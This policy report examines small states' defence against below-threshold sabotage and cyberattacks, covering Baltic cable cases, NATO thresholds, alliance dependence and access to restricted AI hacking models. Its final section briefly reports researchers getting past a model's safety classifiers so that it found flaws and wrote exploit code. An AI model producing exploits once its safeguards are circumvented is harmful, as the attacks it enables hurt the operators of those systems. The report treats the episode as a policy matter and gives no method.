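A Swedish employer can check whether someone already has a wartime post before assigning them another, and Finnish employers can apply in advance to keep essential staff from being called up. A cyber reserve needs to check its members for conflicting posts every year, because specialists change jobs often. A state could also count a hospital's security chief as assigned to the hospital and recruit mobile teams from games companies, universities and consultancies, whose work can wait.

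### Specialists who leave

A team's long-run size is roughly the number of people it recruits each year divided by the share of staff who leave each year. If a state recruits 60 specialists a year and 15% leave, the team levels off at 400. If only 10% leave, it levels off at 600. To reach 600 with 15% leaving, the state would have to recruit 90 a year. Keeping people is usually cheaper than finding 30 more graduates a year in a country the size of Estonia.

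Governments cannot match the pay at large technology companies. Raieste and colleagues suggest other ways to recruit and keep staff, such as security clearances that take no longer than a private firm's hiring process, rotations between jobs, and sabbaticals. They want the state to report every year how many people left, by role. The report should also record where they went, because an analyst who leaves the national response team for a Tallinn bank and joins the reserve still defends the country, while one who moves to London probably does not. Publishing exact figures for a team of six would show an adversary where the country is weak, so the smallest teams should report only to parliament's security committee.

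### Exercises designed to be won

*Train as you fight* (2026), a commentary by Ian West and Keith Gologorsky on American agencies, argues that checklists and response plans are not enough, and that only realistic exercises reveal an organisation's blind spots. But organisers have reasons to avoid realism. If the attackers wipe everything on the first morning and the exercise stops, it wastes the participants' week. Senior people may also be watching. Two Singaporean ministers visited the 2025 exercise, according to MINDEF's *AI-Enabled Capabilities and Collaboration with Industry Elevate Defence of Critical Infrastructure* (2025). Such visits show staff that the work matters, but they also make failure more embarrassing.

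Companies that help write exercise scenarios, as in Singapore, make them more realistic because they know, for example, which pump controller actually fails. But they also know the scenario in advance, so the staff who write it should not defend against it, and the attackers should be free to depart from it.

Even demanding exercises usually have a published date, and participants arrive rested, whereas attackers tend to prefer holidays. Once a year, a state could call up 20 reservists without warning on a Saturday night in July and record how many have logged in after two hours. When defenders lose a scenario, the state should repeat it with the same attack six months later. If they lose again, the report on the first exercise probably led to a new document but no repairs. If no team has lost for three years, the organisers need stronger attackers.

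## Respond to attacks below the threshold of war, alone and with allies

Unlike participants in an exercise, officials dealing with a real incident may not know whether they are under attack. They have to decide whether the incident is connected to others, who caused it, what to tell the public, how to respond and whether to ask allies for help. The hardest cases are below-threshold attacks, which are hostile acts kept too small or too deniable to count as an armed attack that would justify collective self-defence.

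Recent events around the Baltic Sea show how governments make these decisions. Ships dragged anchors across undersea cables in 2024 and 2025, and in November 2026 a group tried to burn down the premises of an Estonian drone maker. These cases involved physical damage and no reported use of AI, but officials who find an AI agent in a ministry's network face the same decisions, usually with less evidence.

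### Join the incident to others

Officials often suspect a campaign because two incidents happen close together. Timing is weak evidence, and AI makes it weaker. Suppose a country suffers 12 serious hacking incidents a year, spread at random. When an undersea cable breaks, there is a 12% chance that at least one falls within two days before or after, so an overlap deserves attention. If AI raises the number of incidents to 120 a year, the chance is 73%, and an overlap is almost no evidence of a campaign.

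A shared recruiter, payments from the same account or a common control server are much better evidence that attacks are connected. A repeated target is somewhere in between. Threod Systems, which makes drones for Ukraine in Viimsi, near Tallinn, faced attempted attacks on 14 and 30 November 2026. In The Insider's *Estonia foils second attempted attack on drone manufacturer supplying Ukraine* (2026), prosecutor Taavi Pern says that investigators are still trying to establish the motive for the second attempt and whether it is connected to the first. Marta Tuul, a spokeswoman for Estonia's Internal Security Service, says that Russian intelligence may try a target again after a failure. That makes a connection plausible, but the first attempt was in the news for two weeks, so someone with a grudge and no link to the first attackers could have read about it.

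A small state needs one team that can spot connections between incidents reported to different agencies. Police hold the reports of arson, the coastguard hears about ships and the national cyber centre sees intrusions, so the team should read all three. It should also record the incidents that turned out to be unrelated. Otherwise its analysts will remember only the coincidences that seemed meaningful.

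### Establish who did it

Investigators have to find out which ship, computer or person caused the harm, whether it was deliberate, and whether a state directed it. Good evidence on one of these questions may not help answer the others. After the 2007 cyberattacks, Estonia could trace much of the traffic to particular machines but never learned who had paid for it.

The tanker Eagle S damaged the Estlink 2 power cable and four telecommunications cables between Finland and Estonia on 25 December 2024. According to the court's account in The Record's *Finland appeals court revives case against Eagle S Officers over cable breaks*, Finnish authorities contacted the ship at 3:20 p.m., and the crew falsely told them that both anchors were up and secured. The ship then sailed on for about 90 kilometres, dragging its port anchor along the seabed, and cut four more cables in just over three hours.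 Armed Finnish units boarded it by helicopter.

The first trial ended in October 2025 when the district court ruled that Finland had no jurisdiction. Under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, only the ship's flag state, in this case the Cook Islands, or the crew's home countries may prosecute after a maritime accident in international waters. In August 2026 the appeals court sent the case back for trial. It accepted that the anchor might have dropped by accident, but held that continuing to drag it after the authorities had contacted the ship was not an accident, and that the harm had occurred in Finland. The Maritime Executive's *Tanker Anchor Dragging Case Reopened by Helsinki Appeals Court* calls a trial of the three officers unlikely, since they have gone home to Georgia and India. The cable's owners want about €105 million from the officers, who could hardly pay it.

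Finland got further with the cargo ship Fitburg, which it seized on 31 December 2025. Demokraatti's *Fitburg-laivan kapteenille ja pursimiehelle ehdotonta vankeutta* (2026) reports the Helsinki District Court's findings of 5 November. The ship dragged its anchor for about 130 kilometres across nine cables and a gas pipeline, damaging two telecommunications cables. Its anchor lock worked, and the anchor had been up when the ship left St Petersburg the day before. The drag mark ran to the edge of Russian territorial waters. The court concluded that the anchor went down between the port and that boundary.

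The Finnish court held that the captain and boatswain of the Fitburg must both have known that the anchor had been lowered, and that the boatswain had helped to keep the ship moving for about two hours after the first Finnish call. Prosecutors did not claim that the captain had ordered the anchor lowered or that the boatswain had helped to lower it. The court found that the purpose was to do society as much damage as possible and that only chance had limited the harm. The captain got three and a half years in prison and the boatswain two years and ten months. They can still appeal, according to The Insider's *Finnish court sentences captain and boatswain of ship that damaged underwater cables* (2026). Both deny wrongdoing and dispute Finland's jurisdiction, according to The Straits Times' *Finland court convicts Fitburg captain and crew member* (2026).

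The court convicted two of the Fitburg's sailors of sabotage. Demokraatti's report mentions no finding that a state ordered it. In August, officials from several countries around the North and Baltic Seas had told The Record that their governments were increasingly confident that the cable breaks were accidents and that the Kremlin had not directed them. The verdict contradicts the accident explanation in the Fitburg's case but leaves open whether the Kremlin was involved.

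The Estonian authorities immediately accused Russia of the attack on Threod. At about three in the morning on 14 November, attackers tried to break windows and pour flammable liquid into the building, but Threod's own guards stopped them (Tambur, 2026, *Estonia plans to close its road crossings with Russia*). Police detained eight residents of Latvia, four of them citizens and four non-citizens, a status that many former Soviet citizens there still hold. Latvian intelligence had led to a joint operation with Estonia, and searches at nine places in Latvia turned up explosive items and ammunition. Margo Palloson, who heads Estonia's Internal Security Service, said counter-intelligence work had shown that the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, coordinated the attack. The Kremlin denies this.

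| Incident | What investigators or courts have established | What remains alleged or open |
|---|---|---|
| Eagle S, December 2024 | The ship's anchor broke five cables; its crew gave a false answer | Criminal guilt, since no court has tried the merits |
| Fitburg, December 2025 | Deliberate sabotage by two crew members, subject to appeal | Who ordered the anchor down, and why |
| Fire at Milrem Robotics, Tallinn, August 2026 | Somebody set the facility on fire | Estonia's claim that Russian intelligence arranged it |
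| Threod, 14 November 2026 | An attempted arson, with eight people detained | The suspects' guilt and the GRU's role |
| Threod, 30 November 2026 | Somebody tried to break a window | Motive, any link to the first attempt, any Russian role |

Finland relied on courts and Estonia on its security service. A court needs proof against a named person, and judging the Fitburg's crew took ten months. A security service can give its judgement in a day and use evidence it would never show a judge, but outsiders have to trust that judgement. Planners need both, because a country that waited for a court to convict the GRU would never respond, and one that relied only on its security service would struggle to persuade doubtful allies.

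AI will probably make it slower to attribute cyberattacks. Investigators have often identified hacking groups by their working hours and language mistakes, but an AI agent works around the clock and writes well. Criminals and spies can also rent the same agent, which makes them harder to tell apart. Sabotage at sea still leaves physical evidence, such as anchor marks on the seabed.

### Tell the public

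Estonia publicly blamed the GRU within about a day of the first Threod attempt. The quick announcement let other drone makers strengthen their security that weekend and gave rumours little time to spread. Raieste and colleagues want the Estonian state to respond this way after every serious incident.

Governments also hope that publicly naming attackers will restrain them. NATO (2019) listed Denmark, Estonia and Lithuania among the allies that had used public attribution to try to change behaviour. There is little sign that this works. The Insider cites a November report by the International Institute for Strategic Studies, a London think tank, which found that sabotage in Europe linked to Russian intelligence had risen by 16% in a year. It might have risen further without public attribution, but nobody can measure that.

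The main argument for delaying an accusation is that it can expose a source. If a service names the organisers of a plot within hours, they will ask how it knew, and may find the informant or stop using the phone that gave them away. The risk depends on what the adversary already knows. After eight arrests, the GRU would have known that the Threod operation had been discovered whether or not Palloson said anything. But an announcement would warn a spy still in a ministry's network, so prompt disclosure makes more sense for sabotage than for espionage.

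Accusing quickly also leads to more mistakes. Suppose a service names the right culprit 90% of the time after one day and 98% after a month. With ten accusations a year, it would be wrong about once a year if it always accused after a day and about once in five years if it always waited a month. Russia could use one false accusation to dismiss the nine true ones. Many commentators immediately blamed Russia for the Eagle S damage. Finland charged the crew but did not say whether a state was involved, so it had nothing to withdraw when officials elsewhere began to think that such cable breaks were accidents.

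A government can release information about an attack in stages. Within hours it can say what happened, what still works and what people should do. Within days it can say who it thinks was responsible and how confident it is. It can hold the evidence for a trial, and it never has to describe its intelligence methods. Singapore did part of this when it named the group UNC3886 as the intruder in its telecoms networks without naming a state. Physical evidence is much easier to publish, because telling the public about a drag mark doesn't expose an informant.

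Small states have less freedom than large ones to name an attacker publicly. Intelligence services that share a secret normally expect the recipient to ask before passing it on. If the best evidence comes from the United States or Britain, the Latvian government may know who attacked it but still need an ally's permission to tell voters.

### Choose a national measure

International law requires different amounts of proof for different responses. A state may take unfriendly but lawful steps, known as retorsion, such as expelling diplomats or closing a border, without proving anything. A countermeasure is a normally unlawful act, such as disrupting another state's servers, and a government may use it only to make a state stop a wrongful act that state is legally responsible for. When private people carried out the act, the state is generally responsible only if it instructed, directed or controlled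 them. Armed force in self-defence requires an armed attack.

A state that uses deniable attacks, for example by hiring criminals through a messaging app, leaves its victim without enough proof to justify a countermeasure, so the victim usually falls back on retorsion. Estonia has tried to widen the options. In 2019 its president, Kersti Kaljulaid, argued that states not directly harmed by a cyberattack may take countermeasures to support the victim. That would help a country with few cyber weapons of its own, but other governments and many lawyers dispute that it is lawful.

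After the November arson attempt, Estonia decided to close its road crossings with Russia. Foreign Minister Margus Tsahkna announced the plan within two days. Daily Baltic's *Estonia to suspend road crossings with Russia from December 1* (2026) gives the terms the government set on 20 November: all five crossings would close to people and vehicles, rail freight could continue under strict controls, and ministers would review the closure after six months. Prime Minister Kristen Michal said security agencies had counted more than ten attacks on Estonia over the years.

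Ministers gave different reasons for the decision. In a statement reported in The Straits Times' *Estonia to close border with Russia for at least six months* (2026), the government called it a response to Russia's hostile actions and mentioned two attacks on defence companies in 2026. Tsahkna said the decision was not connected to the latest suspected attempt. He may have meant that it was a response to the whole series of attacks. If so, that was a sensible way to treat a campaign, but a government that wants to deter an attacker should be clear about what it is punishing.

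The closure would not have stopped the people accused of the attack, who lived in Latvia and could drive to Tallinn without a border check. Tuul also said that closing the border does not prevent sabotage, because Russian services often recruit citizens of third countries. The second Threod attempt happened the day before the crossings closed, so it is not evidence for or against the closure. The measure may still help against espionage, because Russian services have long approached travellers at the border. Finland closed its land crossings in December 2023, and Latvia and Lithuania have restricted theirs, so Estonia's closure also filled a gap between its neighbours' restrictions.

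The closure's value as a punishment is doubtful. Estonia's goods exports to Russia had already fallen to about a third of their 2021 level, so there was little trade left to cut. Much of the burden falls on Estonians with relatives across the border, especially in Ida-Viru County, where most people speak Russian and trust in the state is already uneven. ERR's *Estonian PM* (2026) reports that Michal called the closure effectively indefinite and said rail could be next. But Russia has no reason to change its behaviour if the sanction will stay regardless. Keeping rail open still leaves Estonia something to threaten. The Jerusalem Post's *Estonia shuts border with Russia for six months over alleged sabotage plots* reports that Russia's foreign ministry accused Estonia of planning a new "Iron Curtain" and promised to respond.

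Israel appears to have retaliated in kind. In April 2020 hackers tried to disrupt Israeli water facilities, and Israeli officials blamed Iran. The next month a cyberattack disrupted the Iranian port of Shahid Rajaee, and the *Washington Post* reported that Israel appeared to be behind it. Iranian attacks continued. None of the Nordic or Baltic states could sustain such an exchange with Russia.

Protecting the target often achieves more than punishing the attacker. Threod's guards stopped two attacks, and the company's revenue grew from €3 million in 2021 to €47 million in 2025. The International Institute for Strategic Studies found that sabotage had not significantly reduced European military aid to Ukraine. As long as that is true, a government can take its time choosing a response.

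### Decide whether the attack is one for NATO

Article 5 covers an armed attack, and NATO has gradually widened what might count as one. In 2014 its leaders agreed that a cyberattack could lead them to invoke the article. According to NATO's account of hybrid threats, the alliance has taken the same position since 2016 on hybrid actions, which combine tools such as sabotage, hacking and disinformation. In 2021 the leaders recognised that significant malicious cyber activities might together amount to an armed attack. Defense One (2021) welcomed this as a move from counting single attacks towards judging whole campaigns, but noted that the communiqué still referred to "a cyber attack" and left the decision to the North Atlantic Council, case by case.

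An example with invented numbers illustrates the change. Suppose allies would treat 100 units of harm as an armed attack, and an adversary carries out 12 attacks in a year that do 15 units each. Each attack is far below the threshold, but together they do 180 units of harm. The victim still has to show that one adversary was behind them. If investigators can confidently attribute only five of the twelve, allies will accept a total of only 75, and the campaign stays below the threshold. The 2021 position therefore helps a small state only if investigators can link incidents and attribute them.

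NATO has never published such a number. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, an official repeated the position to Pearson and Landay (2022) and added: "We will not speculate on how serious a cyberattack would have to be." If allies announced a limit of 100, an adversary could safely do 99 units of harm. Without a published limit, the adversary has to leave a margin. The 32 governments can also put off arguing about the limit until they have to, and a small state cannot know in advance how that argument would end.

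By staying well below any plausible threshold for war, an adversary can do damage and spread alarm without risking a war, and each small incident justifies only a small reply. Hired saboteurs are cheap to replace. Allies can argue for months about a broken cable, even if they would agree at once about a missile strike. Kumar, Brown and colleagues note in *NATO Self-Defense* that it is especially unclear what counts as a cyber "armed attack" when nothing physical breaks, as is usually the case with hacking.

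NATO can respond collectively to attacks that do not trigger Article 5. The Atlantic Council's *NATO allies need a plan for addressing threats below the threshold* takes too narrow a view when it argues that, because Article 5 speaks of an armed attack, NATO has no obvious role below that level and responsibility rests with each state. In a Ukrinform interview, *Cognitive warfare plays crucial role in countering hybrid threats*, Admiral Pierre Vandier, one of the alliance's two top commanders, gives the example of Baltic Sentry, a patrol mission NATO set up after cable breaks in the Baltic. The patrols do not stop every ship, since the Fitburg dragged its anchor almost a year later. Allies can also consult under Article 4, which requires only that one of them feels threatened. Estonia did so in September 2025 after Russian fighter jets entered its airspace.

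NATO's 2021 position on cumulative cyberattacks still stands, but the record gives planners no reason to assume that allies have become more willing to use it. In *The Ankara Summit Declaration*, issued on 8 July 2026, leaders reaffirmed Article 5 and mentioned hybrid threats once, in a list. They did not mention cumulative cyberattacks.

A government should usually ask allies for something specific. Estonia needed Latvia's intelligence and police in November, and it got both without a meeting in Brussels. If a government instead asks all 32 allies to declare that an armed attack has occurred and they refuse, the adversary learns that it can safely run a campaign of that size.

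### Compare what partners provide

| Partner | Help against below-threshold attacks | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| NATO | Patrols, consultation, support teams on request | 32 governments have to agree |
| CCDCOE, the Tallinn cyber centre | Research, legal advice, exercises | It does not defend anybody's networks |
| EU | Sanctions, response teams, crisis networks | Sanctions need unanimity, and Norway is outside |
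| Nordic-Baltic Eight | Shared monitoring and fast exchange of information | Political promises without a treaty |
| United States, for Israel | Intelligence, weapons, missile defence | No treaty, and Washington can hold back deliveries |
| United States, for Singapore | Policy dialogue, military cooperation | No promise to defend |
| ASEAN, Poland and India, for Singapore | Training, exercises, exchange of information | Little help during a serious attack |

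The cyber centre in Tallinn is a research and training body outside NATO's chain of command. Its lawyers and exercises help states prepare, but during an attack an Estonian official would call other countries' response teams. NATO has had counter-hybrid support teams since 2018, but they go only where an ally invites them.

Unlike a military alliance, the EU can freeze a hacker's assets or ban a ship's owner from doing business in Europe. *EU response to hybrid threats* (Tóthová and Engel, 2026) describes how the EU has gradually turned a general concern into policies and response mechanisms. Member states can request hybrid rapid response teams under a framework of May 2024 (Council of the EU, *Hybrid threats*), and NIS 2 created a network through which national authorities coordinate during large cyber crises. Sanctions are slow because all 27 members have to agree on names and the EU's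 courts can strike out a listing if the evidence is thin, which again raises the problem of publishing intelligence.

The Nordic-Baltic Eight (NB8) are the seven states discussed here plus Iceland. They share an adversary and an inland sea, so they disagree less than larger groups do. In the UK and NB8's *Joint Statement* (2026), they and Britain welcomed more joint monitoring and rapid information sharing, and committed to closer work on maritime intelligence. Operation Nordic Warden, run by a British-led force to which all eight belong, already uses AI to estimate which ships threaten undersea cables. In June the Nordic-Baltic Prime Ministers (2026) promised to develop shared AI capabilities, including computing capacity, but gave no budget or date. The same day they signed NB8 and Ukraine's *Joint Declaration on Enhanced Security and Defence Cooperation* (2026), which provides for training,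 exercises and information sharing with a country that has faced Russian sabotage and hacking for more than a decade.

Israel depends on the United States for much more than any Nordic state does, and has no mutual defense treaty with it. Israel defends itself against hacking mostly on its own, and it has intelligence that the United States wants in return for its support.

Singapore's looser ties with the United States, Poland, India and its ASEAN neighbours give it many partners to ask for information about a new attack. An adversary cannot isolate Singapore by separating it from a single protector, and Singapore does not need to persuade 32 governments before it acts.

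### Measure dependence function by function

Alliance dependence is the extent to which a state's security functions would fail if an ally withheld protection, intelligence or technology. It is more useful to assess this function by function, as in the register of fallbacks, than as a general feeling about Washington, which is how ministers tend to discuss it. For each function, the government can list what comes from abroad, who could withhold it, how long the country could manage without it and how long a replacement would take. The gap is the replacement time minus the time the country can manage, or zero if the replacement would arrive in time. The figures below are illustrative and describe no particular state.

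| Function | What comes from abroad | Who can withhold it | Can manage without (days) | Replacement (days) | Gap (days) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning of missile launches | Satellite data | US government | 0 | 1,800 | 1,800 |
| Air defence in war | Interceptor missiles | The maker and its government | 20 | 900 | 880 |
| Catching saboteurs | Tips from neighbouring services | Each neighbour | 30 | 365 | 335 |
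| Cable repair | A repair ship | Its commercial owner | 60 | 45 | 0 |
| Spotting intrusions | Samples of malicious software | Several companies and response teams | 10 | 5 | 0 |

The air-defence gap in the table would fall from 880 days to 700 if the state bought enough interceptors to last 200 days, and to 280 if it signed a contract with a second maker that could deliver in 300 days. No small state can close the gap in missile warning by itself, so it makes sense to pay for a share of a European system and accept the risk until that system works.

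The column of names matters as much as the gaps. If one government appears in seven of ten rows, a single dispute with it could affect all seven functions at once. Foreign AI models and chips belong in the same list, because their suppliers also answer to a government.

Denmark has begun to replace some American arms suppliers with European ones. The Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, counts more than $14.5 billion in proposed American arms sales to Denmark in 2025, the most for any country that year. In September 2025 Denmark turned down the largest, an $8.5 billion Patriot air-defence system, and chose a Franco-Italian system with German and Norwegian interceptors. Its government cited price and delivery time, and Stimson considers it too early to tell whether mistrust of Washington played a part.

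Buying from several countries does not always reduce dependence. If each supplying government has a 5% chance of withholding support in a crisis, a weapon that needs parts from two of them has almost a 10% chance of losing support. Two separate weapons that can do the same job are safer, but only if the governments behind them decide independently. European governments probably would not do so in a European crisis.

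The method works badly for intelligence, because a country can count the missiles it lacks but cannot see a warning that an ally chose not to pass on. An intelligence service can roughly measure its dependence on allies by checking where the first clue came from in its last 20 serious cases. In the Threod case, for example, the Latvian service has said that the first clue came from Latvia. If 15 of the 20 clues came from one ally, the country would lose most of its early warning without that ally's information, however good relations look.

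### Greenland and the American guarantee

The gaps in the table are the first argument for relying on the United States. Stimson estimates that replacing what Washington supplies to Europe would take years and cost hundreds of billions of dollars, and would still leave Europeans without the American systems that let their forces fight together. Even without Patriot, Denmark remains a large customer, with proposed purchases of $6.84 billion during President Donald Trump's second term.

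The guarantee also matters for small attacks, because an adversary keeps its campaign below the threshold for fear of a collective response. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an attacker would gain 10 from a larger act of sabotage and lose 100 from a collective response. It would come out ahead on average only if the chance of that response were below 10%. If doubts about Washington lower that chance from 30% to 8%, the attacker has a reason to try something bigger, even though no treaty has changed.

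Trump's demands for Greenland, a self-governing part of the Kingdom of Denmark, have raised those doubts. Stimson describes months of remarks about possible military action to seize it, and shortly before the Ankara summit Trump again threatened to take control of the island. Denmark had sent some 20,000 troops to Afghanistan over 19 years and suffered the most casualties per head of any American coalition partner. A planner in Tallinn may reasonably ask what more a small ally could do to earn reliable protection. Article 5 is also of little use against the United States, because NATO decides by consensus and the United States could block a decision. Denmark's military intelligence service wrote in December 2025 that Washington no longer ruled out using military force even against allies.

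*NATO After Ankara* (2026), by the Tallinn think tank ICDS, offers the best replies. The United States signed the Ankara declaration, which calls the commitment to Article 5 "ironclad", and Trump spoke afterwards of "love" and "unity". European allies and Canada increased defence spending by 19% in 2025, to more than $570 billion. NATO officials think almost 90% of the air-defence gap left by departing American units has already been filled. The Nordic and Baltic prime ministers still called NATO the cornerstone of their security a month before their countries' leaders signed the declaration.

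These replies are uneven. ICDS also records that Trump dodged a question about whether the United States would be there if somebody attacked its allies, so "ironclad" is a weaker assurance than it sounds. Spending is better evidence, but allies can buy equipment faster than they can build a command that works without Americans. ICDS wants Europeans to be able to act through NATO, without an American veto, when Washington cannot or will not take part. That would require new arrangements for planning, command and decisions, which ICDS expects to be contentious. The British-led force in the Baltic already works without Washington, though on a much smaller scale.

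American reluctance would have changed little in the attacks described here. Threod's guards, two neighbouring security services and the Finnish coastguard handled them, and none needed American permission. Doubt about American support matters more for intelligence, and for the fear that keeps attackers from attempting anything larger. In March 2025 the United States stopped sharing intelligence with Ukraine for about a week to put pressure on its government. Ukraine is not a treaty ally, but the episode shows how quickly the United States can cut off intelligence. A Nordic or Baltic state could rehearse such a cutoff by running its duty centre for a week without American reports and then checking what it had missed.

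## Secure access to frontier AI models made abroad

On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreigners, including those in allied countries, from its two newest Claude models. The company could not tell which of its users were foreign, so American customers lost access at the same time. Planners in the nine states therefore need to know who can get the strongest models, who can take them away, and what they would use while access was cut off.

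### Mythos and Project Glasswing

Under restricted access, a developer releases a model only to chosen organisations because of what it can do. Anthropic did this on 7 April with Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that could beat all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the model found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Another was in a line of FFmpeg, a widely used video program, that automated tests had run five million times without catching the flaw.

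Anthropic gave the model to eleven named partners, including Microsoft, Apple and Google, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. This would give them time to repair their products before rival models caught up. All eleven named partners are American.

Small states benefited somewhat from this without having access, because ministries in Tallinn and Singapore run the same operating systems and browsers as everyone else and receive the same fixes. But Microsoft has no reason to look for flaws in Estonia's population register or in a records system that only Latvian clinics use. Anyone looking for those flaws would need both the code and the model.

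Sun (2026), in *Operators of critical services in S’pore must urgently raise defences*, reported in May that Singapore's agencies had no direct access to Mythos. Shanmugam, the national security minister, said the agencies worked closely with the AI companies' engineers in Singapore and decided for themselves which products worked best. In April, the Cyber Security Agency had warned that frontier models could cut the time needed to build an attack from months to hours.

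The EU was in no better position. Until June, the only organisations in Europe with early access to Mythos were British, according to CPO Magazine's *Lead EU Cybersecurity Agency to Receive Early Access to Mythos AI*, and officials were urging European banks to spend much more on security.

### Nineteen days in June

On 2 June Anthropic extended the programme to about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) had reported the day before that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, would be one of them. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026), citing the *Financial Times*, reports that NATO was another. Each new organisation had to meet security requirements before using the model.

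Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that, for most partners, a major attack on their code could affect more than 100 million people. The nine states have about 50 million inhabitants between them, so even a failure of every public system in all nine at once would not reach that figure. When organisations are chosen by how many people an attack on them could affect, a small state's own registers will rarely come first, however much its citizens depend on them.

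A week later, on 9 June, Anthropic released two versions of a stronger model. Fable 5 went on public sale with classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests that look like hacking. Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards, went to a small number of trusted partners.

The US government's order arrived at 5:21 p.m. Washington time on Friday 12 June. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order barred all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using either model, including the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone but kept its older models available.

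A report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards prompted the directive. They got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that eight other models could produce the same demonstration, including a small, older Claude model and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the Amazon report. The government has never published the directive, so outsiders know the case mainly from Anthropic's account.

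On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, 19 days after the order. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* says Mythos 5 returned on 30 June, but according to Anthropic, those American organisations regained access four days earlier.

Foreign partners waited longer for the restricted model. The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026) reports that ENISA had received Mythos 5 and was testing it on 10 September, 100 days after the June extension. By then Anthropic had a newer version, 5.1, but Nieuws.nl's *EU-cyberwaakhond test Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI* (2026) reports that ENISA still had no access to it. The June order may explain part of the delay, since Anthropic was still coordinating with Washington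 over its international partners when the controls ended.

Most defenders lost little in practice in June. Fable 5 had been on sale for three days, so hardly anyone could have come to depend on it, and the previous model still worked. The same order would do far more harm a year after a release, when hospitals and ministries had built the model into their daily work.

### Who can use these models now

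In October Anthropic replaced its invitation list with applications. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* describes three levels, each of which includes the current Mythos models.

| Level | Work allowed | Who may apply | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Incident response, malware analysis, checking flaws | Organisations and individuals | Two days |
| Red Team | Authorised test attacks, writing exploits | Organisations, up to 75 users | Two weeks, currently longer |
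| Specialized | Test attacks on critical infrastructure | Organisations, up to 25 users | None |

Singapore's position is the clearest of the nine. *Anthropic to work with Singapore to evaluate AI models for safety* (Koh, 2026) reports that the digital ministry signed a memorandum with Anthropic on 14 October for technical exchanges on evaluating models. Michael Sellitto, the company's head of policy for the region, said that Singapore gets no priority access to unreleased models, but that any organisation there can apply to the programme. The state's existing ties to Anthropic have evidently not secured it priority, although more than 1,500 officers at the government's technology agency already use Claude's coding tool and Singapore's sovereign wealth fund led a $30 billion investment in the company in February.

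TechCrunch's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries* lists countries that joined in June, citing a *Financial Times* source, and Sweden is the only one of the nine on the list. The list names 14 countries, but the extension covered more than 15, so Estonia or Israel could also have joined. The six EU members have an indirect route through ENISA, and all seven Nordic and Baltic states have one through NATO. Any security team in the nine can now also apply to the programme directly, so a ministry that has not applied should not assume that it would be refused.

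Some of the programme's rules could cause problems for a national cyber centre. Approval covers only an organisation's own systems, so a centre that wants to scan a hospital's software needs a second approval as a managed service, in which its staff run the model and the hospital receives finished reports. On Anthropic's developer platform, if a Red Team or Specialized customer exceeds its user limit, all its workspaces lose the special access until the number falls back within the limit. A centre that added a dozen reservists during an incident could exceed the limit and lose that access.

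A government team that wants Red Team access must disclose its name, leader and approximate size. Anthropic reviews every application for Specialized access, which has the fewest restrictions, together with the US government. A small state that wants this access to test its own power grid therefore has to explain its plans to a foreign company and a foreign government.

Verification may have made allies easier to cut off. In June Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so Americans lost access too, and the government had to handle their complaints. The programme now records each organisation's legal name, address and registration number. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advises companies to consider internal controls for checking the nationality of AI users. If companies adopt them, a future order could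 cut off only foreign defenders. This is an inference, and nobody in Washington has announced such a plan.

American agencies have a further advantage in where they can run the model. Since 30 November, verified public-sector teams have been able to use Mythos 5.2 in a part of Amazon's cloud reserved for American government work, according to Anthropic's *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders* (2026). Approved foreign teams can apply for the same version through ordinary commercial clouds, so by the end of 2026 the main difference between an American agency and an approved allied one was how well the cloud running the model was protected.

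### For and against keeping the tools scarce

The argument for restriction is that a model that finds flaws for a defender can find them just as well for an attacker. Anthropic said in June that it lacked safeguards strong enough for a general release of Mythos-level hacking abilities, and that it knew of no other developer that had them. The British tests later showed that such abilities can be cheap to use, with one successful run against a simulated network costing about $50.

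Shanmugam accepts this argument, although his country is among those that had to wait. In October he compared the tools with weapons, according to AsiaOne, and asked whether anyone would hand "very powerful weapon systems" to everybody. A small state also has a selfish reason to agree, because it has fewer people than a large one to repair its systems and would suffer early if every criminal group got the same model.

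Restricting access only delays the spread of these capabilities, however. Anthropic expected many other companies to have comparable models between December 2026 and June 2027. The delay helps if organisations use it to fix flaws, but early results are mixed. The first partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws, but Anthropic (2026) admitted in October that they had not reduced cyber risk enough. A joint report by three security organisations, cited by CyberScoop in June 2026, concluded that defenders were "likely to be overwhelmed" by attackers who find and use flaws faster than anyone can patch them.

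The main objection to the June order is that it hurts allied defenders more than attackers. Within a week, more than 100 senior American and allied experts had signed an open letter asking Washington to lift it. According to the German Marshall Fund, leading voices called it a self-inflicted mistake that pushed allies away. Instead of applying to an American company's programme, a Russian intelligence unit can use stolen accounts, its own specialists or an open-weight model, none of which the order affected.

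Anthropic's restriction was better justified than the government's order. In April the company chose organisations by what they maintained, and later also by how well they protected their accounts, which are reasonable criteria for access to a dangerous tool. In June the government chose by citizenship. If Anthropic had been able to carry out the order exactly, a Finnish hospital's security team would have lost Fable 5 while an American with unknown intentions kept it.

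Access can also depend on the companies that develop the models. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes organisations lobbying Anthropic for two months to get Mythos, while OpenAI ran a similar vetting system. Neither company is accountable to voters in Lithuania or Norway, and a small ministry has fewer lobbyists than a bank to press for access.

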